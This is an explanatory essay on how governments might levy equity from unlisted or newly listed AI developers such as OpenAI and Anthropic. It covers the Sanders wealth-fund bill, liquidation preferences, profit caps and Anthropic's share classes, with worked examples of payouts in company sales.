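# Levying Equity on Privately Held and Pre-IPO AI Developers

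## What an equity levy is and why unlisted AI companies are a hard case

An equity levy is a compulsory payment to the state that a company makes in its own shares instead of cash. The state becomes a part-owner, so the amount it collects depends on how the company performs. In 2025 and 2026, two American law professors and a US senator proposed such levies on companies that build AI systems. The public would own the shares, which the senator's version would place in a public wealth fund. Such a fund is owned by the state, holds assets, and pays their returns to citizens or public budgets.

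An equity levy on a listed company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would be politically bitter but fairly simple to carry out, because anyone can look up the share price, read the accounts and find a buyer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is unlisted, meaning its shares do not trade on any exchange. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was also unlisted until November 2026. To levy equity from an unlisted company, a government has to work out what the shares are worth and who would buy them without the help of a stock market.

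### Shares, funding rounds and listings

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually gives its holder a vote in choosing the directors, a proportionate part of any dividend (profit that the directors decide to pay out), and a claim on what remains after a sale or winding-up, once lenders have been repaid. Holders normally have no right to return a share to the company for cash, so if they receive no dividend, they have to find a buyer to get money from it. Companies can create several classes of share. Founders and employees tend to hold common shares, which are paid last when the company is sold or wound up. Outside investors usually demand preferred shares, which carry extra rights, typically including payment before the common holders.

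An unlisted company raises money in funding rounds, selling new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. Suppose a company has 900 million shares and sells 100 million new ones at $10 each, raising $1 billion. Its post-money valuation is $10 billion, which is the $10 price multiplied by all one billion shares, although nobody has offered to buy the other 900 million at that price. The round reduces the stake of an employee with 9 million shares from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which investors call dilution.

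A levy can work the same way, except that the company receives nothing for the new shares. To give the public a fraction *t* of a company that has *N* shares, the company must issue *tN*/(1 − *t*) new ones. With one billion shares outstanding, a 5 percent stake takes about 52.6 million new shares, and a 50 percent stake takes another billion. If the company was worth $10 billion before the levy, it should be worth about the same afterwards, since it has neither paid nor received cash. Each share therefore drops from $10 to $9.50 in the first case and to $5 in the second, and investors who dislike the state as a co-owner might push the price lower still. The existing shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their holdings.

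OpenAI's attempts to raise money in the autumn of 2026 show how much a negotiated price can vary. In September, investors offered to buy at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought itself worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). By December 1, the company was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had earlier wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but lowered both figures when investor interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

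A listing replaces this bargaining with a public market. In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the public and an exchange begins trading them. In the United States, the company must first register the shares with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, by filing a registration statement that describes its accounts, risks and share structure. Anthropic (2026) announced its registration statement on October 26, with the standard warning that nobody could buy the shares until the statement took effect. On November 18 it priced the shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

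On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and rose to $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A market price can therefore be volatile. Its advantage for a tax authority is that thousands of buyers and sellers set it in the open, so the taxpayer cannot negotiate it with a few friendly investors.

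A listing also doesn't make every share easy to sell at once. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest offering in history, but at the offer price that was only about 5 percent of the company. Existing holders generally may not sell until a set period after the listing, called a lock-up, has ended.

### What a public wealth fund does

The usual American example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state set up fifty years ago with oil revenue and which pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend varies widely. It was $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the U.S. Senate bill that would create an AI counterpart.

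Oil revenue reaches a state as money, which a fund's managers can spread over many investments. An equity levy would instead deliver large blocks of shares in a few companies from one industry. One of Cameron's main reasons for rejecting the idea in the essay *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) is that technology companies differ from the industries that usually finance such funds. The income is also doubtful. Many AI companies reinvest their money, and Semafor quoted one sceptic who expected no "dividends in any normal sense for a very long time". A fund could therefore hold valuable shares but have little to pay out unless it sold them or borrowed against them.

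### The proposals

*Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), by the tax scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, is the fullest academic case for an equity levy. They propose a one-time tax, payable in equity, on companies that develop generative AI. They argue that the public is owed a share because developers trained their systems on copyrighted work and personal data without permission, and because the technology may displace workers and concentrate wealth. They also want the public to have a voice in the boardroom, where owners can see information and act before harm occurs.

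The rest of their argument is about tax design and bears directly on young companies. An income tax collects nothing while a company runs at a loss, which technology companies often do for years before they dominate a market. A tax paid in shares collects its portion at the start. It can also reach tax-exempt organisations and, more easily than an income tax, activities abroad. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that compliance would be cheap because large companies issue shares routinely. That is true for the company, but the fund then has to value, vote and eventually sell the shares, which is most of the work when the company is unlisted.

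The two scholars expect a hard fight in the courts. Shareholders would argue that the tax is a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation at fair market value, or that it is a "direct tax", which Congress must apportion among the states by population. The scholars also foresee avoidance, corruption, and worries about competition from foreign developers. They concede that any answer about whether the levy would deter investment is speculative, but they judge AI lucrative enough to withstand it. They have one precedent for payment in shares. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave people whose faces appeared in the database of Clearview AI, a private face-recognition company, a 23 percent stake in the business.

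Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced an equity levy bill, S. 4825, on June 18, 2026. It would make each covered company issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50 percent of its equity. The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from four lines of business: data centers for AI, the chips and other hardware for them, the development or manufacture of advanced robots, and "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The bill would therefore cover chipmakers and data-center operators as well as the famous laboratories, and it could cover unlisted companies a small fraction of OpenAI's size.

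The bill briefly addresses several of the practical questions. The company would transfer shares of every class in proportion to those outstanding, and would owe more shares whenever it issued new equity to others. The Treasury could value unlisted holdings by the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and the fund could distribute 5 percent of its average value each year. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on company boards. Companies that mix AI with other business would have to separate the two within 90 days of the bill's enactment or of coming under its terms, according to BillTrack50's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

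Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should share in the proceeds and have a say in how fast the technology moves. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and the first payments at more than $1,000 a person. These figures are consistent, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million people, but paying this would require the fund to turn that much paper value into cash every year. The announcement also promises that if AI companies lost value, the companies and not the federal government would bear the losses. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, because a fund that owned half of a company would bear half of any fall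 in its value.

According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), OpenAI proposed its own version in April 2026, a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching government ownership to officials well before Sanders went public. On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. Tom's Hardware relayed in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* that Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund modeled on Alaska's. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

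A month earlier, on June 5, President Donald Trump had told journalists that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, Lichtenberg reported. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that his administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. On the morning of Trump's remarks, David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had attacked Sanders's plan as nationalization that would speed up a fusion of corporations and government.

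Anthropic appears not to have taken part in these talks. Freifeld and Alper reported for Reuters on July 2 that, according to a source, the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. This evidence is thin, since the source was anonymous and Anthropic declined to comment, and it covers only the position that summer. Nor does Anthropic's absence from the talks show that it opposes the general idea. The findings in Sanders's bill quote it in favour of a sovereign wealth fund, though the quoted words do not endorse any particular levy.

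### Levies and gifts

OpenAI's offer and Sanders's bill would both give the public shares, but they are very different legally, though press coverage often conflates them. A levy needs an act of Congress, applies to every company that meets its definition, and fixes the percentage and kind of share by law. A donor has a say in all of these. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (2026) gives the range under discussion as 1 to 5 percent, at most a tenth of Sanders's figure. A donor could offer shares without votes, or shares that rank behind everyone else's, and the government could only accept, refuse or bargain. A gift avoids the constitutional challenge, because a company that gives its shares away willingly cannot claim a taking.

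It is unclear how willing such a company would be. The report of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of one of the company's models, GPT-5.6. Semafor noted that companies find it hard to refuse Trump, and treated the export controls his administration had placed on Anthropic as a possible means of pressure. The government would also have a conflict of interest. Axios pointed out that if it owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to restrict an OpenAI model.

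None of these schemes has become law. As of August, BillTrack50 listed no action on S. 4825 after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Who is still unlisted

Of the five developers that press reports have linked to a government stake, only OpenAI remained unlisted at the start of December 2026. Google and Meta have traded publicly for years, and Anthropic went public on November 19. xAI has been part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June, raising $75 billion. Investors can therefore buy xAI only together with SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. A levy on the AI business alone would first require separating it from the rest of SpaceX, and Sanders's bill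 would delay the tax until the separation was complete or its deadline had passed.

OpenAI's listing date has kept changing. The company filed confidentially for an offering in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). EconoTimes now puts the listing in the first half of 2027.

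### Price, structure, saleability and timing

A levy on such a company faces four difficulties that a levy on Alphabet does not. One is that its shares have no public market price. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March round, a 5 percent stake was worth $42.6 billion, the figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The same stake would be worth $62.5 billion at the valuation the company sought in December and $75 billion at the one it had in mind in September. The government can collect a percentage of the shares without settling on a valuation, but it needs one if the law demands a sum of money, compensates shareholders or pays out a fraction of the fund's value every year.

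A levy set as a percentage of shares is ambiguous when a company has several classes of share. Five percent of the common shares and 5 percent of the preferred may bring very different sums in a sale, and some shares carry far more votes than others. The money and votes the public receives therefore depend on a share structure that the founders and investors designed for their own purposes.

The size of a levied stake makes it hard to sell, as much as the lack of a public market does. Half of Anthropic at its offer price would be worth about $750 billion, some nine times what the largest public offering in history raised. OpenAI's shares have no public market, and by December 2 the company had found buyers for about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). A fund selling even a 5 percent stake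 privately would need to raise several times as much from a similar group of investors.

The state must also decide when to collect. If it takes shares now, later funding rounds may dilute its stake, and the shares may become worthless if the company fails. If it waits for a listing, the shares will have a market price and, in time, buyers. But the company decides when to list, and a levy due at listing gives it a reason to delay.

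## Choosing which shares to take when some are paid before others

When a buyer pays $60 billion for a company, some shareholders are paid before others, and those last in line may get nothing. The company's charter, the legal document that sets out the rights of each class of shares, determines the order. A fund that owns half of the shares could therefore receive half of the price or only about a fifth of it, depending on which class the law required the company to issue.

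### Who gets what in a sale

American start-ups with outside investors usually incorporate in Delaware, and many base their charters on a model from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. Under the September 2023 version of the NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a preferred share receives either its liquidation preference or what it would receive if converted into common shares, whichever is larger. The liquidation preference is the share's original price times a negotiated multiple, plus any declared but unpaid dividends. Common holders divide whatever remains. These terms apply to a winding-up and to most mergers and sales of the business. If there is too little money to pay preferred holders in full, they split it in proportion to their claims.

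Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a fifth of a company. If the company sells for $300 million, a fifth of the price is only $60 million, so the investor takes the $100 million preference and leaves $200 million for the common holders. If it sells for $1 billion, the investor does better by converting to common shares and receives $200 million. Without the preference, the founders could sell the company the day after the investment for little more than the cash in its bank account and keep four-fifths of the investor's money.

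Two other terms can further disadvantage common holders. Seniority means one class collects its whole preference before the next class collects anything. Holders of participating preferred shares collect their preference and then take a proportionate part of the rest, as the law firm Nixon Peabody explains. In the $300 million sale, a participating investor would receive $100 million plus a fifth of the remaining $200 million, or $140 million in all.

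Both terms are unusual. Non-participating shares are the most common kind, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* gives a multiple of one and equal ranking among investors as the norm, though it warns founders that later investors may ask for seniority. Anthropic followed this norm before it went public. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, lists the same terms for each series of preferred shares sold from May 2023 to May 2026: a multiple of one, equal rank, no participation and one-for-one conversion. The price per share, and so the preference on each share, ranged from $11.23 to $589.01.

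### Three forms of payment

Bearer-Friend and Polcz set out three ways for a company to pay an equity levy. The simplest is mirrored issuance, in which the company issues new shares of every class it already has, in the existing proportions. Bearer-Friend proposed this in 2023 to finance a reparations fund from all companies listed on American exchanges. Mirrored issuance requires no new legal instrument, and companies already know how to issue each class. Private investors who hold the same shares also want to protect their value and dividends, so the fund need not police the company alone.

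The two scholars see two faults in this levy. First, companies with different share structures would hand over different rights, even if each gave up the same percentage. A company with only common shares would hand over common shares, while another would hand over several classes with unequal votes. Second, the levy would reach too far, because a share in a company covers all of its business, including the parts unrelated to AI. In reply to their own second objection, they say that AI has driven up these companies' share prices.

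Alternatively, the company could move its AI business into a separate entity and give the fund a stake in that. The levy would then reach only AI, and the law could prescribe the same kind of entity and stake for every taxpayer. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that this would ease some difficulties of taxing a company under a nonprofit. But the parent company would control the entity, and no independent investors would hold the same interest as the fund. If the entity earned $10 billion a year before the parent overcharged it by $6 billion for computing power, a fund that owned half the entity would have a claim on $2 billion of profit instead of $5 billion. The fund might also be unable to sell its stake.

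As a variation, the law could leave the business where it is and specify a new kind of share, with terms such as board seats, votes or a right to profits. The law would need a version for each legal form, since AI developers include partnerships and limited liability companies as well as corporations. The share could also carry no control rights, like the government's interest in a wealth-tax proposal by the legal scholars Galle, Gamage and Shanske, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite. The example terms in *Sharing the Algorithm* do not include a place in the order of payment, but that term can matter most if the business is sold for a low price.

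### What the Sanders bill would take

The U.S. Senate bill uses mirrored issuance for its 50 percent levy. It also requires AI to be separated from other business, which partly meets the objection that mirroring reaches too far. This separation is stricter than the separate entity in the academic proposal. No company with another kind of business may own the AI company or share a director with it, so there is no parent that could drain its profits.

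The company must pay with newly issued shares, not shares it has bought back. This means it never has to spend cash buying shares to pay the levy, and the new shares dilute every holder within a class equally. Under a related clause, buybacks do not reduce the number of shares on which the levy is calculated. Otherwise a company could reduce its levy by buying out some of its investors beforehand. If a company pays too little, the penalty raises the government's target from 50 to 60 percent.

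The bill also overrides the company's charter, including any limit on the number of shares and any requirement that shareholders approve new ones. Without this override, a levy on an unlisted company would probably fail. A charter authorizes a fixed number of shares, and the NVCA drafters note that many venture investors refuse to authorize a significant number of spare common shares. Shareholders who stood to lose from the levy could then block it by voting against authorizing more shares.

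American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a center-right think tank, presents the override as one of several ways the bill displaces a company's own decision-making. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the bill may face a constitutional challenge. In such a challenge, preferred holders would have a more specific grievance than common holders, because they paid for a defined place in the order of payment and the government would join them there without paying.

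### A $60 billion sale

A simple example shows the effect of the choice. Investors paid $1 billion a share for 40 preferred shares, so their preferences total $40 billion. Founders and employees hold 60 common shares. The preferred shares rank equally, do not participate and convert one for one. If the company sells for $60 billion without a levy, converting would give the investors 40 percent of the price, or $24 billion. They take their $40 billion preference instead, and the common holders get $20 billion.

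Under a 50 percent mirrored levy, the company issues 40 preferred and 60 common shares to the fund. There are now 80 preferred shares with preferences totaling $80 billion. The price covers three-quarters of that, so each preferred share receives $750 million. The fund and the investors each get $30 billion for their 40 preferred shares, and the common shares, including the fund's, get nothing.

If the law instead requires payment in common shares only, the company must issue 100 of them to give the fund half of the new total of 200 shares. The investors still take their $40 billion first. The other $20 billion is divided among the 160 common shares, at $125 million each, which gives the fund $12.5 billion and the founders and employees $7.5 billion.

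At a price of $300 billion, the fund receives the same amount in either version. An equal split among 200 shares gives $1.5 billion a share, more than the $1 billion preference, so every preferred holder converts. The fund's 100 shares then bring it $150 billion. The table gives these results and two more, in billions of dollars.

| Sale price | Levy | Fund | Investors (old preferred) | Founders and employees (old common) |
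|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | – | 40 | 0 |
| 40 | Mirrored | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | Common only | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | None | – | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | Mirrored | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | Common only | 12.5 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 100 | None | – | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | Mirrored | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | Common only | 37.5 | 40 | 22.5 |
| 300 | None | – | 120 | 180 |
| 300 | Mirrored | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 300 | Common only | 150 | 60 | 90 |

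Mirroring gives the fund half of the price in every case, because the fund owns half of every class. Payment in common gives it half only once the price reaches $200 billion, where an equal split is worth as much to the investors as their preference. Below that, the extra money the fund gets from mirroring comes from other holders, and the sale price determines which ones. At $40 billion it comes entirely from the investors, because the common holders would have received nothing under either method. At $60 billion the fund gets an extra $17.5 billion, of which $10 billion comes from the investors and $7.5 billion from the common holders. From $80 billion to $200 billion the investors recover their full preference, and the common holders bear the whole difference.

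Many of those common holders are employees who receive part of their pay in common shares or options. Without a levy, they begin to receive money once the price passes $40 billion. A mirrored levy raises that threshold to $80 billion. A company in difficulty would then find it harder to use shares to keep its staff, when it can least afford to pay them more in cash.

Giving the fund liquidation preferences also raises a question of fairness, because a preference returns money that an investor put in, and the fund has put in nothing. In the $60 billion sale, it would collect $30 billion on preferences it never paid for. Supporters can answer that the levy is meant to give the public half of the company, and that half of the common shares alone would not provide half of its value. Both arguments seem sound to me as far as they go, but they support different choices of security.

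Moving the AI business into a separate entity would not avoid the problem. Suppose the company puts everything into a subsidiary with a single class of share and gives the fund half. If the subsidiary sells for $60 billion, the fund and the parent company each receive $30 billion. The parent's share all goes to its investors, because it is less than their $40 billion preference. The results match mirrored issuance at every price in the table, so preferences give a government no reason to choose one form over the other.

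At the 5 percent that OpenAI reportedly discussed, a $60 billion sale would bring the fund $3 billion if the company had mirrored its share classes and about $1.6 billion if it had paid the levy in common stock. The investors would recover their full $40 billion either way, so this smaller levy would shift the entire cost to the founders and employees.

The class of share matters little while a company keeps its value, but a great deal if that value collapses. Anthropic, for example, had about 1.64 billion shares at its May 2026 round, an estimate that divides the round's valuation by the price per share on Forge. Suppose the company had paid a 50 percent levy in common shares just after that round and then sold itself for the same $965 billion. The newest investors would have taken their preferences, the others would have converted to common shares, and the fund would have received about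 $467 billion, compared with $482.5 billion from a mirrored levy. In a sale at $200 billion, the fund would have received about $52 billion instead of $100 billion.

### A new class of share

A legislature might compromise by creating a new class of shares that ranks equally with common shares but has some other protection. One option is a top-up clause, which would let the fund take the shortfall from the other common holders if its shares bring less than half of the sale price. In the $60 billion sale, the investors would receive their $40 billion, and the fund would be entitled to $30 billion but could take only the remaining $20 billion. At $100 billion, the fund would get its full $50 billion and leave the founders and employees $10 billion, as under mirroring.

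This is a poor compromise. It protects the investors in the worst sales and does nothing for the employees. The fund's shares would also only nominally rank equally with common stock, because the clause produces the same payments as a preferred class paid after the investors and before everyone else.

A right to dividends or to a buyback would harm employees less but would give the fund little protection. According to the NVCA, most companies with venture funding do not have the cash flow to pay dividends. Delaware law also limits buybacks to a company's surplus, roughly the amount by which its net assets exceed the face value of its shares. A failing company may have no surplus, so the fund might be unable to use its buyback right when it most needed to.

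A right of consent is the more promising protection. The fund would hold shares that rank with common. The company could freely issue preferred shares on normal market terms (a multiple of one, equal rank and no participation), but it would need the fund's consent to create any claim ahead of the fund's shares on terms more generous to investors. In the $60 billion sale, the fund would still receive only $12.5 billion, which is less than under mirroring, but the employees would receive something. The drawback is that a company close to failure often has to offer generous terms to attract new money, and a public body might take too long to approve them or refuse for political reasons.

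### How investors might respond

Investors would write their next contracts with the levy in mind, and if the fund held only common shares, they could ask for terms that give them more of the price before common holders are paid. If, in the example, the 40 preferred shares became participating, the investors in a $60 billion sale would collect their $40 billion preference and then a fifth of the remaining $20 billion. The fund would receive $10 billion instead of $12.5 billion. In a $300 billion sale, it would receive $130 billion instead of $150 billion. A preference of one and a half times the original price would leave the fund with nothing in the $60 billion sale, because the investors would take the full amount.

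Founders and employees would also lose from such terms, so they have a reason to resist, but investors could pay them to agree. For example, the investors could raise their preference by $10 billion and promise half of the increase to employees as bonuses. In the $60 billion sale, the investors would then get $45 billion instead of $40 billion, and the founders and employees would get $8.75 billion instead of $7.5 billion. The fund's share would fall by half, to $6.25 billion.

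A fund with a large stake could use ordinary voting rights to block new preferred shares issued at its expense. Under the model charter, a new series of preferred shares requires a shareholder vote, and a fund with half of the votes could defeat it. A fund with 5 percent could not, but the founders and employees would then own most of the common shares and bear most of the loss, so there would be less to gain from such a deal. The fund would be most exposed if it held a large stake without votes, as it would under an interest with no control rights.

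Mirroring is much harder to get around with special share terms. If new investors negotiated a double preference or seniority, the bill would require the company to issue the fund an equal number of the same shares. Investors could still improve their position against the common holders, but not against the fund.

The investors' better response would be to lend money instead of buying shares. The U.S. Senate bill defines equity interests as stock or, in a partnership, an interest in its capital or profits, which excludes ordinary loans. If the investors in the example had lent their $40 billion, the company would have had only its 60 common shares to mirror. In the $60 billion sale, the lenders would recover everything, and the fund would split the remaining $20 billion with the founders and employees. The fund would get $10 billion, a third of what it got from mirroring when the investors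 held preferred shares, and less than it would have got from a levy in common shares.

A plain lender gives up any share in the company's success, which is the main reason to invest in an AI developer, but a convertible note would restore much of that share. The Treasury could try to close the gap by treating some investor loans as stock in the regulations the bill tells it to write. It would then have to distinguish those loans from the ordinary borrowing AI companies use to pay for data centers.

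## Levying companies with profit caps, nonprofit owners or special voting shares

In most companies, an investor who owns a tenth of the shares has a claim on a tenth of the profits and usually gets about a tenth of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic departed from this because their founders wanted to limit how much investors could earn from AI or how much control they had over it. A levy of a fixed percentage of such a company's shares can give the public much less money or influence than the percentage suggests, and sometimes more influence than the legislature intended.

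### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose investors and employees in such a company hold capped units, which receive the company's first $200 billion in payouts. The nonprofit receives everything after that. A 5 percent levy on the capped units can bring the public fund at most $10 billion. If the company eventually pays out $1 trillion, that is only 1 percent of the total. To collect 5 percent however much the company pays out, the law must also take 5 percent of the nonprofit's claim. The table gives the fund's receipts in billions of dollars.

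| Total paid out | 5% of capped units only | 5% of nonprofit's claim only | 5% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 400 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The capped units are the better asset if the company does only moderately well, because their holders are paid first. But the case for levying AI companies rests largely on the chance that they become enormously profitable, and if they do, a levy on the capped units alone collects the smallest fraction of the profits.

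Copying the units exactly would also fail because OpenAI set its cap as a multiple of the money invested. The fund would invest nothing, so even a cap of 100 times its investment would be zero. The law would have to assign the fund's units a notional investment, such as the price private investors paid for each of theirs.

### Ordinary stock and a warrant

OpenAI abandoned the caps in October 2025, when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Investors and employees exchanged their capped interests for ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's announcement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI has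 since sold new shares, so these percentages are out of date.

The change makes a levy much simpler, because 5 percent of the stock is now a claim on 5 percent of all payments to shareholders, however large. The remaining complication is the Foundation's warrant, a right to acquire shares in the future, which will bring it additional stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The announcement did not give the number of shares. If the warrant increased the total number of shares by a tenth, a public stake of 5 percent would fall to about 4.5 percent.

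A large levy could also make the warrant worthless. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at its recapitalisation, so with no new shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would value it at $5 trillion. A 50 percent levy would halve the share price, so the company would have to reach $10 trillion for the price to rise tenfold from its original level. Warrant terms often adjust the price target when a company splits its shares, and the Foundation would surely argue that a levy should trigger the same adjustment. The law should settle in advance whether it does, because a great deal of money could be at stake for both sides.

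The Foundation would lose half the value of its existing stake, about $65 billion at the 2025 valuation. Critics could fairly object that this takes money from a charity. Supporters could answer that the Foundation's directors choose its causes, whereas voters would have some say over a public fund. A legislature persuaded by the objection could return part of the levied stock to the Foundation, but the fund would then own a smaller share than the headline rate.

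### Why a nonprofit has nothing to hand over

The levy can apply to OpenAI's stock because the Foundation owns shares in a company that can pay dividends. It could not take a comparable stake in the Foundation itself, because a charity normally has no shareholders and American tax law forbids it to distribute its earnings to insiders. The Foundation may spend its earnings on its charitable work or save them.

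Bearer-Friend and Polcz recognise this limit. They think a government could claim governance powers at a nonprofit parent, because it has a board like any other corporation, but could not claim profits. The charity's property must stay in charitable use unless someone buys it at fair market value. They would therefore have the subsidiary issue the equity, much as Microsoft invested in OpenAI's subsidiary rather than its nonprofit parent.

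A share levy can reach a charity's AI business only if that business is in a subsidiary. The U.S. Senate bill would take half of a corporation's stock, but a charity that developed AI itself, as OpenAI did before 2019, would usually have no stock. It would therefore apparently owe nothing, however valuable its models. A legislature could require the charity to move its AI business into a subsidiary, or tax the charity in cash. It could also rely on voluntary grants, since charities may give money to public bodies for public purposes, but the charity's directors would decide how much to give.

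The bill's ban on sharing directors with organisations outside AI creates a further problem for OpenAI. At the recapitalisation, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. They would have to leave one of the two boards within 90 days, unless the Treasury found a way to count the Foundation as an AI company. If making grants for medical research is a "business", the bill's ban on outside owners might also force the Foundation to give up its shares.

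### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has a complex set of share classes, although PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, described it as structurally simpler than OpenAI because it is a single corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
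|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
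| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It is meant to ensure that the company balances profit against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trustees appoint their own successors.

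Suppose Congress took a 50 percent levy in new Class A and Class N shares and left the other classes alone. The fund would have a claim on half of Anthropic's profits and own half of the Class A shares. Because Class A has only 49.9 percent of the general vote, the fund would have 24.95 percent. The founders' single share would outvote it on three board seats, and the trust would fill the other four. The U.S. Senate bill instructs the fund to put as many representatives on each board as its shares entitle it to elect, but in this case the fund could not elect any directors.

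The fund's influence could grow later without any change in the law. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Class A would then have the entire general vote, and the fund would have half of it. The fund would also gain similar influence whenever most of the founders could not agree, because their share would then follow the split among the Class A votes. Until then, according to the filing, ordinary Class A holders will generally not affect the result of a vote, "regardless of how they vote".

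A levy before the listing would have given the fund more influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that common shareholders then elected two directors, preferred shareholders one and the trust four. Half of each class of shares would have given the fund half of the votes for the three seats that shareholders elected, enough to stop anyone else from filling them without its agreement. Anthropic created the founders' share immediately before the offering, so a government that plans to collect at a listing may find that the founders have already rewritten the voting rules.

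### Copying a single share

The Senate bill might avoid this result because it requires payment in every class of stock. Taken literally, that requirement includes Classes F and T, so Anthropic would have to issue the government a second founders' share and a second trust share.

The filing gives 50.1 percent of the general vote to Class F as a whole. If two Class F shares split that equally, each would carry 25.05 percent. Together with its 24.95 percent from Class A, the fund would have exactly half of the general vote. It could block any ordinary proposal and would win any vote in which one other shareholder joined it. The extra share, which has no claim on profits, would thus give a fund that was otherwise a powerless minority shareholder practical control of three board seats.

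The second trust share would cause a stalemate. With one Class T share each, the government and the trust would have equal votes on the other four seats, and neither could elect anyone without the other. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect a successor, so the sitting directors would remain and vacant seats could stay empty. The government would therefore have a veto over new appointments to the majority of the board. Some supporters of public ownership might welcome this, but the trust is meant to be independent of the company's owners, and it would lose that independence from the largest owner.

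Class E shares raise the same question on a smaller scale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If they do so through a Class E vote, a government that held half of the Class E shares might be able to stop them.

The levy rate also matters, because mirroring a single special share gives the government almost no power at 5 percent but a veto at 50 percent. If a class has one share, a 5 percent levy would require the company to issue one-nineteenth of a share, since 1/19 is 5 percent of the new total of 20/19. The fund would have a twentieth of the votes in the founders' class and a twentieth in the trust's, and the existing holder of each class could always outvote it.

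Giving the government a literal copy of these shares might not work, because the bill's override of company charters does not clearly extend to the terms of the shares themselves. The founders' share depends on the founders' membership of a particular company, and the trust's share has a function that makes little sense for any other holder. Anthropic could argue that the government must accept those terms along with the stock.

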